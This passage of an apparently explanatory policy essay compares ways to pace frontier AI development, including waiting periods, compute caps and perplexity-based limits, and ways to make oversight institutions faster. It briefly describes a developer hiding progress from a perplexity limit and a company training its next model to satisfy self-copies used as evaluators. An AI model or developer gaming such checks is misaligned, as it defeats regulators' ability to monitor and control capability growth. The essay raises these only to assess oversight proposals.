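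Attackers also have to adopt AI, but they can do it faster than most firms. A criminal group doesn't need to get approval from a procurement department or worry that an agent's mistakes will upset customers. It can send the same agent against thousands of targets and ignore the failures.

Slow adoption can make the victims worse off. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Organisations that take months to install a security update are therefore exposed throughout that time. Official warnings were slow too, with the FBI warning on 5 December of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure that had been running since at least October, according to Newsweek.

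Adoption is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly AI changes ordinary jobs and company profits, but a poor guide to harm that a small number of users can impose on everyone else. Regulators may have years to respond to changes in jobs and profits, but only weeks to respond to that kind of harm.

### Slowing development down

One way to close the gap is to slow AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this.

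Amodei proposes that after a company trains a significantly more capable model, it wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Unlike the pretraining delay, this wait applies again to every new model that advances the frontier.

Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the last. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the older model get as much done as they would in seven days with the new one, so they lose seven days. After five generations, they have lost 35 days. A repeated two-week wait can therefore cause a longer delay than a single six-week pause.

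Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table shows their results beside the project's own estimates, but the delays aren't strictly comparable because the estimates use different milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
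|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
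| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing might add "an extra year or two", and none of the waiting periods comes close. Waits of 14 days would add only 84 days over six generations of models, even if all research stopped during each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day version, comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

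*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap in the last row. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, it would have to shift most of that to serving customers or to safety work.

The square-root formula for research from the previous section suggests that cutting the computing power for experiments from 64% to 15% would lower the rate of discovery to √(15/64), or 48% of what it was. If AI does the research and has to share the same chips, research labour would fall in proportion too, and the rate would drop to 23%. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) narrowly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally combine them, because a cap slows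 research at once and a wait does more in the long run.

All the delays in the table depend on one group's model of how AI research speeds itself up, so a mistake in that model would affect every row. For example, if chips already limit research more than they do in the model, waiting periods would matter less and a cap would matter more.

The main practical objection to slowing down is international rivalry. Amodei opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and says that leading US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than this lead allows, and so wants an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing down in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker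 American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If they are right, slowing down alone would still shrink the US lead, but by less than if China kept its current pace.

### Limits tied to what a model can do

Legislators could instead write a rule in advance that takes effect when models reach a certain level. Pachocki suggests common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough.

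A limit like this could work almost as fast as a trading halt, because a computer can calculate perplexity automatically. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of *e*<sup>−100</sup>, they alone add 0.5 to its average loss. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, 0.156 a year, that would hide more than three years of progress. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

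A bigger weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit the company had adopted in 2023 might not have taken effect at any point in that period. Larsen and colleagues still think such limits would be useful alongside other measures.

Tests of particular abilities, such as finding security flaws, are closer to the harm that regulators want to prevent. But they take longer, and a model that fails today may pass next month with better tools or instructions. The SAFE AI Act leaves the choice of measure open, so CAISI could change a bad one without a new law from Congress. The Act would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. It would also let CAISI require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could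 in effect ban fully automated AI research.

### Faster institutions

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to rely less on detailed rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but a competitive market of independent verifiers could. Private verifiers could probably hire and change their methods faster than a government agency. But if developers choose and pay them, the most lenient verifier may win the most business, a problem critics saw in credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testers might be both faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

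Evaluators who work inside a company can notice a problem sooner. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some who have access much like an employee's. They could see a new model before its release, whereas an agency that waits for public incidents starts weeks or months later. They would still need someone with the power to act on what they report.

Agencies could also use AI. Hundreds of copies of a model could sort breach reports as they arrive or test a new checkpoint overnight. An agency that received 830 reports in 16 days might then notice a pattern on the second day. But if the agency tests a company's model with copies of that same model, the copies may share the model's blind spots, and the company may train its next model to satisfy them.

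AI also wouldn't speed up every part of an agency's work. Suppose a regulation takes 18 months, including six for analysis and drafting. If AI makes those two tasks ten times faster, the regulation still takes 12.6 months. US agencies usually give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and a major rule generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. Congress could shorten these periods, but they give the people affected by a rule time to point out its mistakes.
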